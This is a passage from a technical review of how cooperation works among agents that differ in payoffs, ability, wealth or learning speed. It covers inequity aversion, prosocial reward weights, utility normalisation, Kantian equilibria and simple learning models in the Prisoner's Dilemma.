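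A surplus of this kind also appears when two agents differ in scale. Willis and colleagues triple one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and subtract a tiny amount from that player's payoff for defecting alone, so that mutual cooperation still yields the largest total. The thresholds for the prosocial weight are then almost exactly 1 for the large player and 1/9 for the small one. The small player must hand over half of its reward. The large player needs to hand over only 1/18 of its own, but it can keep no more than half, and the rest is surplus. If the surplus goes to the small player, both end up with 6, whereas the game itself would have given the large player 9 and the small player 3.

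Willis and colleagues note that the large player could object to this and propose a contract under which it defects and the small player cooperates. That contract would preserve the three-to-one ratio and reduce the total by almost nothing. They leave the fairness of the final distribution to further work. Their method also requires a common currency that all players value equally, so it provides no way to compare agents whose rewards have different units.

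### Estimating the level in simulated worlds

Nobody can write out the payoff table for a game like Harvest, where agents make thousands of moves. Such games are modelled as Markov games, in which actions produce rewards and move the game from one state to another. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They train them on their own rewards alone, which usually produces selfish behaviour. Then they lower s in steps and look for the highest value at which the collective return is not significantly worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the agents have to abandon habits that used to earn them rewards.

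In Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents can exhaust the apple patches they feed on, the average collective return was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the self-interest level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some of the seven agents clean a river, it lies between 0.25 and 0.29.

These figures look low partly because each agent splits what it gives away among six others. The corresponding prosocial weight on every other agent is between 1/3 and 2/5 in Commons Harvest and between 2/5 and 1/2 in Clean Up. Group size has the same effect in the three-player games above, where s* falls from 3/4 to 3/5 even though the required weight on every other agent stays at 1/3.

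The method can also show that a game is not a dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not raise the collective return. When the researchers mixed cooperative and defecting policies, the collective return was highest with one defector among five agents.

The estimates depend on how well the agents learn. Even after the tragedy in Commons Harvest had disappeared, seven agents together collected less than one trained agent could alone. The agents were also identical, and all shared the same fraction of their rewards. The paper suggests separate fractions for different types of agents as future work, so no such estimates exist yet for unequal agents.

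### Taking logarithms

Xu and colleagues replace each payoff with its logarithm before applying the prosocial weight. Maximising the sum of the logarithms also maximises the product of the payoffs, and so the Nash welfare. Economists and engineers call the resulting outcome proportionally fair, meaning that in a move to any other possible outcome, the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less.

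In the game between A and B, mutual cooperation gives A 1.5 and B 4.5. If B defects, A's payoff falls by 67% and B's rises by 33%. Mutual cooperation is therefore better by this standard, although the total payoff would be higher if B defected. Percentage changes are the same in any unit, so the difference in scale no longer matters.

With logarithms, cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator when log R + a·log R ≥ log T + a·log S, or

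a ≥ log(T/R)/log(R/S)

Xu and colleagues prove this for players with identical payoffs. If the payoffs differ, the same steps give agent i a threshold of log(Tᵢ/Rᵢ)/log(Rⱼ/Sⱼ). Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a constant changes neither ratio. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. It stays the same for both agents if we halve A's payoffs and multiply B's by 1.5.

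This threshold is lower than the 1/2 required by the linear sum, but a weight just above it makes cooperation the better choice only against a cooperator. Against a defector, the threshold with logarithms is log(P/S)/log(T/P), which is 1 in this game. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation at weights between 0.26 and 1. With the linear sum, any weight above 1/2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

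The other drawback of logarithms is that the result depends on the zero point. The two prisoners' payoffs are negative, so they have no logarithms. Even when payoffs are positive, adding a constant changes the thresholds. If we add 4 to B's original payoffs only, B's threshold falls to 0.12 and A's rises to 0.86. B now loses only a small percentage when A defects, so A, the poorer agent, must give B a much higher weight for that loss to outweigh its own gain. If we add more than 5, A's threshold exceeds 1, and A's defection increases the product of the payoffs.

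Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest payoff any player can receive. This fixes a zero point, but it also turns the lowest payoff into zero, which has no logarithm. They avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that all payoffs are positive. When they train agents in Clean Up, they also assume positive rewards and take the logarithm of each agent's expected long-run return.

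### Which rewards survive a shift or a change of scale

Range normalisation handles both kinds of difference. It subtracts an agent's lowest payoff from each of its payoffs, then divides each result by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A's and B's payoffs also become these values after any shift or positive rescaling.

The table shows the smallest weight that makes cooperation a best reply to a cooperator, first for A and then for B. For inequity aversion, the weight is β, and "none" means that no β below 1 is enough, whatever α is.

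| Social reward | Equal agents | B's payoffs raised by 4 | A's payoffs halved, B's multiplied by 1.5 | Changes under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 1/3, 1/3 | none, 1/3 | none, 3/5 | both |
| Prosocial sum | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 3/2 | rescaling |
| Prosocial sum of logarithms | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.26 | shifting |
| Prosocial sum after range normalisation | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | neither |

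Inequity aversion also becomes insensitive to both changes if one normalises the payoffs first, and both agents then have a threshold of 1/3. A designer who knows the payoffs could instead leave them unnormalised and set each agent's weight by hand.

Agents can still differ after range normalisation. The skipper with the illegal buyer has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The other skipper's become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their thresholds are then 0.53 and 0.42, closer together than the original 2/3 and 1/3. They should still differ, because the skipper with the illegal buyer is more tempted.

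### Whose gains count

After normalisation, moving from the worst outcome to the best counts the same for every agent, so A's range of 1.5 units counts as much as B's range of 4.5. If the units are arbitrary, because a programmer scored one agent's apples at 0.5 and another's at 1.5, rescaling loses no meaningful information. But if they stand for tonnes of fish, normalisation treats a small catch and a large one as equally important. Any common scale involves a judgement about how much each agent's gains count. Even the linear sum assumes that a unit is worth the same to everybody.

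Economists defend the judgement behind range normalisation under the name of relative utilitarianism. Their defence starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the choice between available options must not depend on how people rank unavailable ones. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weaken the conditions, mainly so that the strength of people's preferences can count. They prove that the only rule that meets the weaker conditions is to normalise each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and add up the results.

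Peitler and Schlag (2024) repeat an example in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that shows why the strength of preferences should count. Four children in a kindergarten prefer option x, where each gets 1,001 toys, to option y, where each gets 1,000. The fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. Under a rule that uses only the children's rankings, x has four votes and y has one.

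Utilities here come from choices between gambles. If an agent is indifferent between R for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of its best outcome and a 1/3 chance of its worst, R has a normalised utility of 2/3. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between the options' equivalent chances of the best outcome. Under their impartiality axiom, two options are equally good for society if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. This axiom leads to relative utilitarianism when combined with standard axioms of rational choice and the principle that society should respect unanimous preferences.

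Karni and Weymark accept the objection that their measure rests on a value judgement, but argue that the judgement is fair. The measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Karni and Weymark follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote that this assumption rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

Some critics remain unsatisfied with normalisation. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists Arrow, Amartya Sen and several others among them, and cites the example of a rich and a poor person facing small gambles over a dollar. Normalising utilities over these gambles alone makes the dollar count the same for both.

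Another criticism is that the ranking of two outcomes can change when a new option extends somebody's range. When the illegal buyer turns up, the skipper's best payoff rises from 4 to 5, and the normalised value of keeping to the quota together falls from 0.75 to 0.6, although nothing about the legal catch has changed. Peitler and Schlag show that one can take the range either over the options available now or over all those possible in a given setting. The second choice avoids this dependence on the available options, but somebody then has to decide what counts as possible. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that people who always want more income have no best outcome.

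The choice of scale can reverse a practical decision. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Separate prices give students a benefit of $10,000 and adults $61,250. The single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, so it is better by total dollars. If one instead divides each group's benefit by the most it could get, which is its benefit when the firm sells at cost, separate prices score 0.25 for each group, and the single price scores 0.06 for students and 0.33 for adults. Separate prices are then better if the groups are the same size.

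Fleurbaey and Zuber propose another normalisation, which gives everyone's utility the same level and slope at the poverty line. Among people who dislike risk, an extra dollar then counts for more below the line than above it. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes a convention in computer science that makes each agent's utilities for all items add up to 1. Applied to the four payoffs of a game, this removes differences of scale but not the effect of adding a constant to one agent's payoffs. If we add 4 to each of B's payoffs and then divide each agent's payoffs by that agent's total, A needs a prosocial weight of 1.3 and B needs about 0.19.

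## Game theory: inequity aversion when some members of a group are more able

The games so far have offered each agent only two choices, but in most joint work agents decide how much to contribute, and an abler agent achieves more with the same effort. If everyone shares the result equally, the abler agent has reason to put in more effort than the others for the same reward. Kölle, Sliwka and Zhou (2016), in *Heterogeneity, inequity aversion, and group performance*, study how inequity aversion affects such a group and whether its members should start with equal wealth. The full derivations are in a chapter Kölle wrote with the same co-authors in *Heterogeneity and Cooperation* (Kölle, 2012).

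### The model

Two agents, i and j, choose their efforts eᵢ and eⱼ at the same time. Together they produce the output

Y = aᵢ√eᵢ + aⱼ√eⱼ

where a is an agent's ability. Because of the square roots, each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. A unit of effort costs the agent c. Each agent starts with wealth w and receives a benefit gY from the output, whoever produced it, so agent i's payoff is wᵢ − ceᵢ + gY.

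The benefit gY is the same for both and cancels out when they compare payoffs. What remains is the difference in wealth minus effort costs, D = (wᵢ − ceᵢ) − (wⱼ − ceⱼ). Fehr and Schmidt's formula then gives agent i the utility

Uᵢ = wᵢ − ceᵢ + gY − α · max(−D, 0) − β · max(D, 0)

A selfish agent works until one more unit of effort would bring it less than c, which happens at e = (ga/2c)². Inequity aversion in effect changes the cost of effort. For an agent that is behind, a unit of effort costs c and puts it c further behind, so it counts as (1 + α)c. For an agent that is ahead, the same unit reduces a lead it dislikes, so it counts as only (1 − β)c. An agent that ends up behind therefore contributes the selfish effort divided by (1 + α)², and one that ends up ahead contributes the selfish effort divided by (1 − β)². If the two end up equal, each agent's effort can be anywhere between these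 two values.

### Equal wealth and a demotivated expert

Suppose the abilities are 20 and 10, with g = 0.2, c = 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, and the agents' total wealth is 20 units. The table lists the more able agent's figures first. Payoffs exclude any penalty for inequity, and where several equilibria exist, the table shows the one with the highest efforts.

| Agents | Starting wealth | Efforts | Output | Payoffs |
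|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10, 10 | 4, 1 | 50 | 16, 19 |
| Inequity-averse | 10, 10 | 2.04, 1.56 | 41.1 | 16.2, 16.7 |
| Inequity-averse | 12.34, 7.66 | 6.25, 1.56 | 62.5 | 18.6, 18.6 |
| Inequity-averse | 13.5, 6.5 | 6.25, 0.51 | 57.1 | 18.7, 17.4 |

With equal wealth, the selfish agents end up with unequal payoffs because the abler one does four times as much work for the same benefit. Inequity-averse agents narrow this gap, but mostly wastefully. The less able agent works somewhat harder, but the abler one, whose effort is worth more, halves its effort, so output falls by almost a fifth.

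If the abler agent starts out 4.69 richer, its extra wealth exactly offsets its extra effort costs, so working harder than the other agent no longer leaves it behind. If it worked less, it would come out ahead, and β penalises that. The less able agent gives up 2.34 units of wealth but still gains, because its share of the larger output outweighs the loss. With a gap of 7, as in the last row, the less able agent stays behind at any reasonable level of effort, and now it, rather than the abler agent, cuts its effort.

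Equal wealth does less harm when abilities are closer together. Kölle shows that the more able agent contributes less than a selfish agent would only if aᵢ > aⱼ/(1 − β), which here means more than 1.25 times the other agent's ability. The less able agent's extra effort can make up for a small reduction, so with these weights output falls below the selfish level only when the ratio of abilities is about 1.43 or higher. In Kölle's example of a group with abilities of 12 and 10, equal wealth can raise output from 24.4 to 27.5.

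### More aversion, more imposed inequality

The best difference in starting wealth is

wᵢ − wⱼ = g²(aᵢ² − aⱼ²) / [4c(1 − β)²]

A planner would choose this gap whether they wanted to maximise the sum of the agents' utilities or cared only about the worse-off agent. The gap is zero only if the agents are equally able. Otherwise it grows with β. In the example, it is 3.75 for β near 0.11, 4.69 for β = 0.2 and 12 for β = 0.5. Agents with a higher β are willing to match each other at higher levels of effort. Since the abler agent always does four times as much work as the other at the best outcome, the difference between their costs also grows, and more wealth is needed to cover it.

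Kölle and colleagues therefore conclude that more inequity-averse groups need more inequality, meaning inequality in what agents start with, so that they end up equal. This conclusion applies to only one half of inequity aversion, because α does not appear in the formula. A higher α makes equal starting wealth more damaging but does not change the best gap.

Group composition matters only if wealth is equal. If two agents of each ability from the example all have the same wealth, pairing agents of equal ability yields a total effort of 15.6, while two mixed pairs yield 7.2. With the best wealth gap, the mixed pairs also reach 15.6.

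### What the result depends on

The weakest assumption is that agents include each other's effort costs when they compare outcomes. If they compare only wealth and benefits, they can't change the gap between them, because both receive the same benefit. They then choose the same efforts as selfish agents would, and imposing a difference in wealth adds a penalty without changing what they do. Whether a designer should impose inequality therefore depends on whether the social reward includes effort costs.

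There is more than one defensible way to count effort. Gill and Stone (2014), in *Desert and Inequity Aversion in Teams*, model team members who compare what they receive with what they feel they deserve for their work, and show that aversion to inequality net of effort costs is a special case of this model. They note that when agents differ, desert could depend on the cost an agent bears or on what it produces. When wealth is equal in the example, the abler agent bears 1.3 times the other's effort cost but produces 2.3 times as much, so it has a much stronger complaint if desert depends on output.

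The model also gives both agents the same benefit from the output. A larger benefit for the abler agent could replace the wealth gap. At the best effort levels in the example, a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the agents' shares of the output would offset the difference in their costs, although changing the shares would also change how hard each agent wants to work. If the less able agent benefited more, the abler one would need a larger initial wealth advantage. In Kölle's laboratory groups, unequal benefit and unequal ability had opposite effects on cooperation.

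Kölle restricts β to at most 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the agents' efforts in the best equilibrium maximise the group's total payoff (16 and 4 in the example). Above 1/2, agents would match each other even at wastefully high efforts, and both would prefer an equilibrium with less work. If they can settle on that equilibrium, the best gap stays at 12 however much β rises, so stronger aversion is no longer linked to greater inequality.

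The harm from equal wealth comes from the aversion to being behind, as in the prison game, and it disappears when α is zero. The abler agent then never contributes less than a selfish one would, and output in the example is 52.5 with equal wealth. A wealth gap still raises output to 62.5.

The planner also has to know which agent is more able. If the planner gives the extra 4.69 to the less able agent, efforts and output are the same as with equal wealth, but the more able agent is left much further behind.

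Finally, the result depends on agents reaching the best of many equilibria. With a gap of 4.69, the abler agent's effort can be anything from 5.2 to 6.25, provided the other's is 4.69 lower, and output ranges from 52.7 to 62.5. Even the worst of these equilibria produces more than selfish agents would. But a gap of 1 can lead to an output of 38.8, less than with no gap. For the agents with abilities of 12 and 10, equal wealth can lead to an output anywhere from 18.9 to 27.5, so inequity aversion may help or hurt them depending on which equilibrium they reach. Gill and Stone also find that when identical agents feel guilty about getting more than they deserve, effort is higher in some equilibria than it would be without the guilt and lower in others. Kölle defends the assumption that agents reach the best equilibrium by citing experiments in which people who could exchange messages beforehand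 usually did so.

The direction of the effect can also depend on the form of the model. In Kölle's model, the cost of effort does not affect whether equal wealth makes the more able agent exert less effort than it would if it were selfish. In *Inequity-aversion and relative kindness intention jointly determine the expenditure of effort*, which also models teams with unequal members, inequity aversion helps cooperation when the marginal cost of effort is high and can harm it when that cost is low.

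### When everyone scales contributions alike

Inequity aversion changes what an agent wants, whereas the economist John Roemer proposed changing how it decides what to contribute. A selfish agent considers whether it would gain by changing its own contribution while the others keep theirs. A Kantian agent, named after Kant's principle of acting as one would wish others to act, considers whether it would gain if everybody changed their contributions in the same proportion. Contributions are in a Kantian equilibrium when no agent would want to scale them all up or down. Roemer proved that if everyone contributes, and contributions either always help others or always hurt them, the equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse.

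*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies agents with unequal endowments. Each of two agents divides its endowment between a public good and its own consumption. Its utility is ln B + ln c, where B is the sum of both contributions and c is now its own consumption. The product B × c ranks outcomes in the same order, so it serves as a score below.

The Kantian rule works well between equals. If both agents have 6, selfish agents each contribute 2 and score 16, while Kantian agents each contribute 3 and score 18. The table shows the results when one agent has 4 and the other has 8, with the poorer agent listed first.

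| Rule | Contributions | Public good | Consumption | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0, 4 | 4 | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| Kantian, scaling contributions | 2, 4 | 6 | 2, 4 | 12, 24 |
| Kantian, scaling consumption (equal split) | 1, 5 | 6 | 3, 3 | 18, 18 |

The poorer agent may refuse to cooperate. When agents scale contributions, each gives half its endowment. The poorer agent, which gave nothing in the selfish outcome, loses half its consumption in return for a public good that is only 50% larger. Sloev and Lianos show that it prefers the selfish outcome when the other agent is more than 25% richer. The richer agent always prefers to cooperate.

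A transfer can remove this barrier. If the richer agent gives the poorer agent between 1.33 and 2.67 units before they start, both do better under the Kantian rule than under selfishness. Sloev and Lianos show this for inequality just above the threshold and leave the general conditions open. Their formulas imply that a suitable transfer exists at any level of inequality, as long as the poorer agent receives it only for cooperating. But the range of suitable transfers can be narrow, such as 0.8 to 0.9 when the endowments are 1 and 9.

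Even agents that are willing to cooperate may disagree about what to scale. They could also apply the rule to consumption, asking whether they would gain if everybody consumed proportionally more or less. In one equilibrium under this version, both agents consume the same amount. The poorer agent then scores 18 instead of 12, and the richer one scores 18 instead of 24. Both versions treat the agents alike, but in different respects, which Sloev and Lianos describe as solidarity in burden and solidarity in outcome.

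By Sloev and Lianos's formulas, the richer agent prefers equal consumption to the selfish outcome only until it is about 2.41 times as rich as the poorer one, although they say this preference holds however unequal the endowments are. With endowments of 4 and 10, for example, the poorer agent scores 20 and the richer agent 25 when both are selfish. Scaling contributions to endowments would give them 14 and 35, so the poorer agent would reject it. Equal consumption would give them 24.5 each, so the richer agent would reject it. Without a transfer or a different split, both agents remain selfish.

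Another problem with scaling consumption is that it does not determine how much each agent consumes. With endowments of 4 and 8, any division of 6 units of consumption is a Kantian equilibrium as long as the poorer agent gets no more than its endowment. Both agents prefer the result to selfishness if the poorer agent gets between 2.67 and 3.33, but within that range one agent's gain is the other's loss. If they expect to disagree, they may settle for scaling contributions, which has a single equilibrium, or not cooperate at all. For equal agents, an equal split is the obvious choice because scaling contributions would give the same result.

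The designer of a system could settle the division in advance by setting minimum contributions. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that such minimums can turn any efficient outcome in which everybody contributes into a Kantian equilibrium. In the case of 4 and 8, suppose the richer agent must contribute at least 4 and the two scale only what they give beyond their minimums. Each then adds 1, and both consume the same amount. The Kantian rule makes the outcome efficient, but other minimums would lead to other divisions, so whoever sets them decides how much each agent gets.

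This all assumes that agents keep to the rule once they adopt it, even though they would gain by breaking it. When both agents scale their contributions in the example, the poorer one could raise its score from 12 to 16 by contributing nothing, and the richer one could raise its score from 24 to 25 by contributing 3 instead of 4.

A rule or preference that works between equals can therefore fail when unequal agents decide whether to join, how much to contribute or how to divide the gains. A transfer of wealth can help in both models, but in opposite directions. In Kölle and colleagues' model, a planner gives more to the abler agent to keep it working, while in Sloev and Lianos's, the richer agent pays the poorer one to take part. Both analyses compare equilibria without modelling how agents would reach them. Agents that learn by trial and error could settle at any of the many equilibria in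 Kölle and colleagues' model, or at none, and one may adapt faster than the other.

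## Models of simple learners: what differences in learning speed do

Learning speed can determine which equilibrium agents reach, even though it does not change the equilibria themselves. In a fixed environment, an agent's learning rate mainly affects how soon its strategy settles. When several agents learn at once, each one's environment includes the others' changing strategies. A fast learner responds to what the others are doing now, while a slow one still largely follows its old strategy, so the order in which agents change can alter the outcome for all of them.

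### A population of selfish learners

Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Cooperating costs an agent c = 0.5 and gives its partner b = 1. A strategy consists of two probabilities: reciprocity p is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness q is the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. An agent that always defects has p = q = 0, and tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat also returns all cooperation, but it forgives some defections, in this game half of them. (The model keeps both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so no strategy is perfectly strict.)

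At each step, every agent shifts p and q in the direction that most improves its average payoff against the population. Starting from random strategies, agents with the same learning rate of 0.2 ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat and payoffs came close to 0.5, the most that everybody can earn at once.

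Whether an agent gains by cooperating depends on how strongly its partner responds, measured by p − q. If the agent cooperates in one more round out of a hundred, its partner cooperates in p − q more rounds out of a hundred. The agent gives up c and gets back b(p − q), so it gains only if its partner's p − q exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here. A partner who always cooperates and one who always defects both have a p − q of zero, so a selfish learner does best to defect against either.

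### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

With random strategies, p − q averages zero, well below the threshold, so all agents begin by lowering both their reciprocity (p) and their forgiveness (q), and forgiveness falls sharply. The fast learners soon defect almost all the time, which leaves their partners almost no cooperation to reciprocate. An agent facing only defectors lowers its forgiveness 999 times as fast as its reciprocity. Much of the fall in slow learners' probabilities happens in this later period, so those that started with a high p still have it when their forgiveness is nearly gone. When all agents learn at the same rate, their probabilities fall at the same time, and they lose more of their highest values of p.

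In the next stage, every agent has the minimum forgiveness and only reciprocity changes. The population with equal rates enters this stage with a higher average p but a lower maximum. The maximum matters because two highly reciprocal agents can sustain long runs of mutual cooperation. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, one partner with a p − q of 0.9 outweighs about 42 unconditional defectors for an agent with the same p − q, but only one or two for an unconditional defector. A few strong reciprocators can therefore make one another more reciprocal while the defectors still have no incentive to change.

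Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates at the start of the unforgiving stage. A population that had varied rates until then still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to a single, sufficiently low rate. One that had equal rates until then still ended in defection after switching to varied rates. The distribution of p at the start of the stage had largely determined the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin also proved conditions on this distribution that guarantee a move towards defection or towards tit-for-tat, but neither population met them when it entered the stage.

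In the third stage, the population moves towards generous tit-for-tat. The strongest reciprocators start to forgive first, soon after step 4,500, before the unconditional defectors change. They can forgive this early because their payoffs depend most on other strong reciprocators. By step 5,800 every agent has the maximum p, and the average q is 0.41.

In the last stage, q slowly approaches about 0.5. When average forgiveness rises above that level, an agent can profit by defecting, and a few begin to. The others then become less forgiving, which makes exploitation less profitable. After 25,000 steps, all but one agent had the maximum p. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 agents for another ten billion updates, at a hundred times the original rates, and the sample moved steadily closer to generous tit-for-tat. Under generous tit-for-tat, p − q equals c/b, so no agent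 can gain or lose by changing its own strategy.

### Shocks, group size and noise

Generous tit-for-tat is fragile because agents lose nothing by drifting away from it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if all agents in a population with equal learning rates shift together to a strategy with a slightly lower p − q, the population cannot return, provided the learning rate is not too high. They also simulated 500 populations of 250 agents in each condition, moving a random share of the agents a short distance in random directions. Every agent in every population returned to the maximum p when learning rates varied, but no agent did when the rates were equal.

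Results were more predictable in the larger group. With 10 agents, much of the range of settings produced cooperation in some runs but not in others. With 1,000 agents, a sharp boundary separated the settings that led to defection from those that led to cooperation. More variation in rates allowed cooperation at lower ratios of benefit to cost, but at some ratios no amount of variation was enough.

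Varied learning rates aren't the only way to get this result. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update, a population with equal rates also approached generous tit-for-tat. Two noisy learners that met only each other usually failed: of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation. (These pairs had less noise than the populations, so the comparison does not isolate the number of agents.)

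Slow learning also depends on there being some reciprocity to preserve. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents start with strategies spread over the whole range, so some are highly reciprocal from the outset. The agents also know exactly which change would help them most, whereas a real learner has to estimate this from a limited number of encounters. They remember only the partner's last move, which excludes strategies that also depend on their own last move, including extortionate ones.

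### Pairs of learners

When there are only two learners, no other agents can sustain reciprocity while they defect. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, about one in eight random strategies has p − q above 1/2. A population of 2,500 therefore starts with about 310 such agents, which is enough to sustain reciprocity if the slower learners among them keep most of their own. Both agents in a random pair start above 1/2 only about 1.6% of the time, close to the 1.1% of noisy pairs that kept cooperating.

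Two learners can also settle into lasting inequality. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) models two selfish learners that adjust the same two probabilities. With T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable, and so is a range of outcomes in which one agent exploits the other. In the most unequal outcome, the exploiter cooperates a quarter of the time and earns 3.25, while its partner cooperates two thirds of the time and earns 1.17. The exploiter earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and its partner earns slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so neither gains by making a small change.

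Such outcomes are stable only if T − R exceeds P − S, so that defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against another defector. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, the two gains are equal, so by this analysis their pairs could end only in full cooperation or full defection.

Fujimoto and Kaneko then made one agent learn 3, 10 or 30 times as fast as the other, and the set of stable outcomes did not change. The resting points stay the same because neither agent has a reason to change its behaviour there, and a higher learning rate only multiplies a change of zero. It was less obvious that the same points would stay stable.

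Relative speed could still plausibly affect who exploits whom, because it changes the agents' path, and the stable outcome they reach is sensitive to that path. In one set of runs with equal speeds and R = 3.25, Fujimoto and Kaneko changed only the second agent's initial forgiveness. At 0.1 both agents ended up cooperating, at 0.25 the first exploited the second, at 0.65 both cooperated again, and at 0.7 the second exploited the first. Their test did not measure whether a difference in speed can also change which agent exploits the other.

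In another model, similar learning speeds help agents cooperate. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) studies pairs of agents that learn to predict the results of each action, then choose the action whose predicted results best match their preferences. This approach, called active inference, comes from theoretical neuroscience. Two identical agents first defect, then alternate between defecting and cooperating, and finally cooperate for good. Doubling their shared learning rate halves the time this takes but does not change the result.

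If two agents learn at different rates, the faster one tries cooperation first and meets a defector. It learns to expect a poor reward from cooperating, while its partner learns to expect a good one from defecting. They reach lasting cooperation only if they happen to try it in the same round, before their predictions become hard to change. Demekas and colleagues found that agents with similar learning rates were more likely to cooperate, although the pattern was irregular. When agents chose their actions with some randomness, they could reach cooperation with more combinations of learning rates.

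The identical pairs succeed in large part because they are exact copies. Without randomness, they always make the same move, so each learns that its defection brings defection and its cooperation brings cooperation. With a small difference in learning speed, they no longer always make the same move. In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, by contrast, agents do not need to change at the same moment, and it helps that some change late.

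### The Red King effect

Learning speed can also affect how two cooperating sides divide the gains. In biology, the Red Queen is the idea that competing species must keep evolving to hold their place, which favours fast evolution. But in mutualism, where two species benefit each other, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that the slower-evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share.

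Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the model as a form of Chicken. If both partners are generous, each gets 1.5. If only one is generous, it gets 1 and the selfish partner gets 2. If neither is generous, both get nothing. Generosity pays only while less than two thirds of the other species is generous. In the long run, one species becomes entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. When both evolve at the same speed, each species ends up selfish from half of the starting points. When one evolves eight times more slowly, the slower species ends up selfish from most of them.

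If both species start less than two thirds generous, as they do in four ninths of all starting points, each gains by becoming more generous. The faster species passes two thirds first, and from then on the slower one does better by being selfish. Slowness helps it in the same way that being unable to back down helps a bargainer. If both start above two thirds, which happens in one ninth of cases, both become more selfish and the faster one wins. In the remaining four ninths, one species starts above two thirds and the other below, and the less generous one wins regardless of speed. Even an extremely slow species therefore wins from at most two thirds of starting points.

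The advantage can shift between the slower and the faster species. Gokhale and Traulsen also considered groups of 20 in which one generous member is enough to produce the benefit. The critical share of generous individuals then drops from two thirds to about 6%. From almost every starting point, the species that becomes selfish first gains the advantage, so the faster species usually wins. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also change which species benefits. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between species, though, Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, again found an advantage for the slower species, since the faster one becomes highly cooperative and gets little in return.

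These models describe evolution, but the same kind of equation can describe two simple learners if the share of generous individuals in a species is read as one agent's probability of being generous. In the two-species game, a slow learner can then get a larger share at its partner's expense. In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, slow learners do worse at first because they keep cooperating with defectors, but everyone later benefits from the reciprocity they preserved.

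### Adding a social reward

The agents described so far have no social reward and cooperate or defect based only on their own payoffs, so these models cannot show whether inequity aversion or a prosocial sum works when learning speeds differ. No published study appears to have combined social rewards with different learning speeds, and Demir and colleagues leave varied learning ability to future work.

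The nearest is McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which changes what one learner in a pair is trying to achieve. Each learner tries small random changes to its strategy. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. The alternative learner keeps some changes because they raise the total payoff and others because they narrow the gap between the two payoffs. The probability of using the first test is

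ω = exp(−gap²/2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, it is about 61% at a gap of 0.1 and 1% at a gap of 0.3. The learner therefore tries to increase the total when payoffs are nearly equal and to restore equality when they are not.

In a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, only about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation. When one of the two used the alternative rule, most pairs did. A learner that considered only the total payoff cooperated even with a selfish partner that defected, and one that considered only the gap between payoffs got equal but low payoffs. A rule combining fairness with the learner's own payoff, the closest of these to inequity aversion, did about as well as selfishness, so the concern for the total was essential.

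The alternative rule also takes time to show a benefit. Selfish learning does better when the rules are compared after fewer than about 20 learning steps, but after about 60 the alternative does better, whatever rule the partner uses. The gains depend on a selfish partner learning that cooperation benefits it, so a slower partner would presumably delay them. McAvoy and colleagues report similar results for asymmetric games, but they used the same search step size in all their examples.

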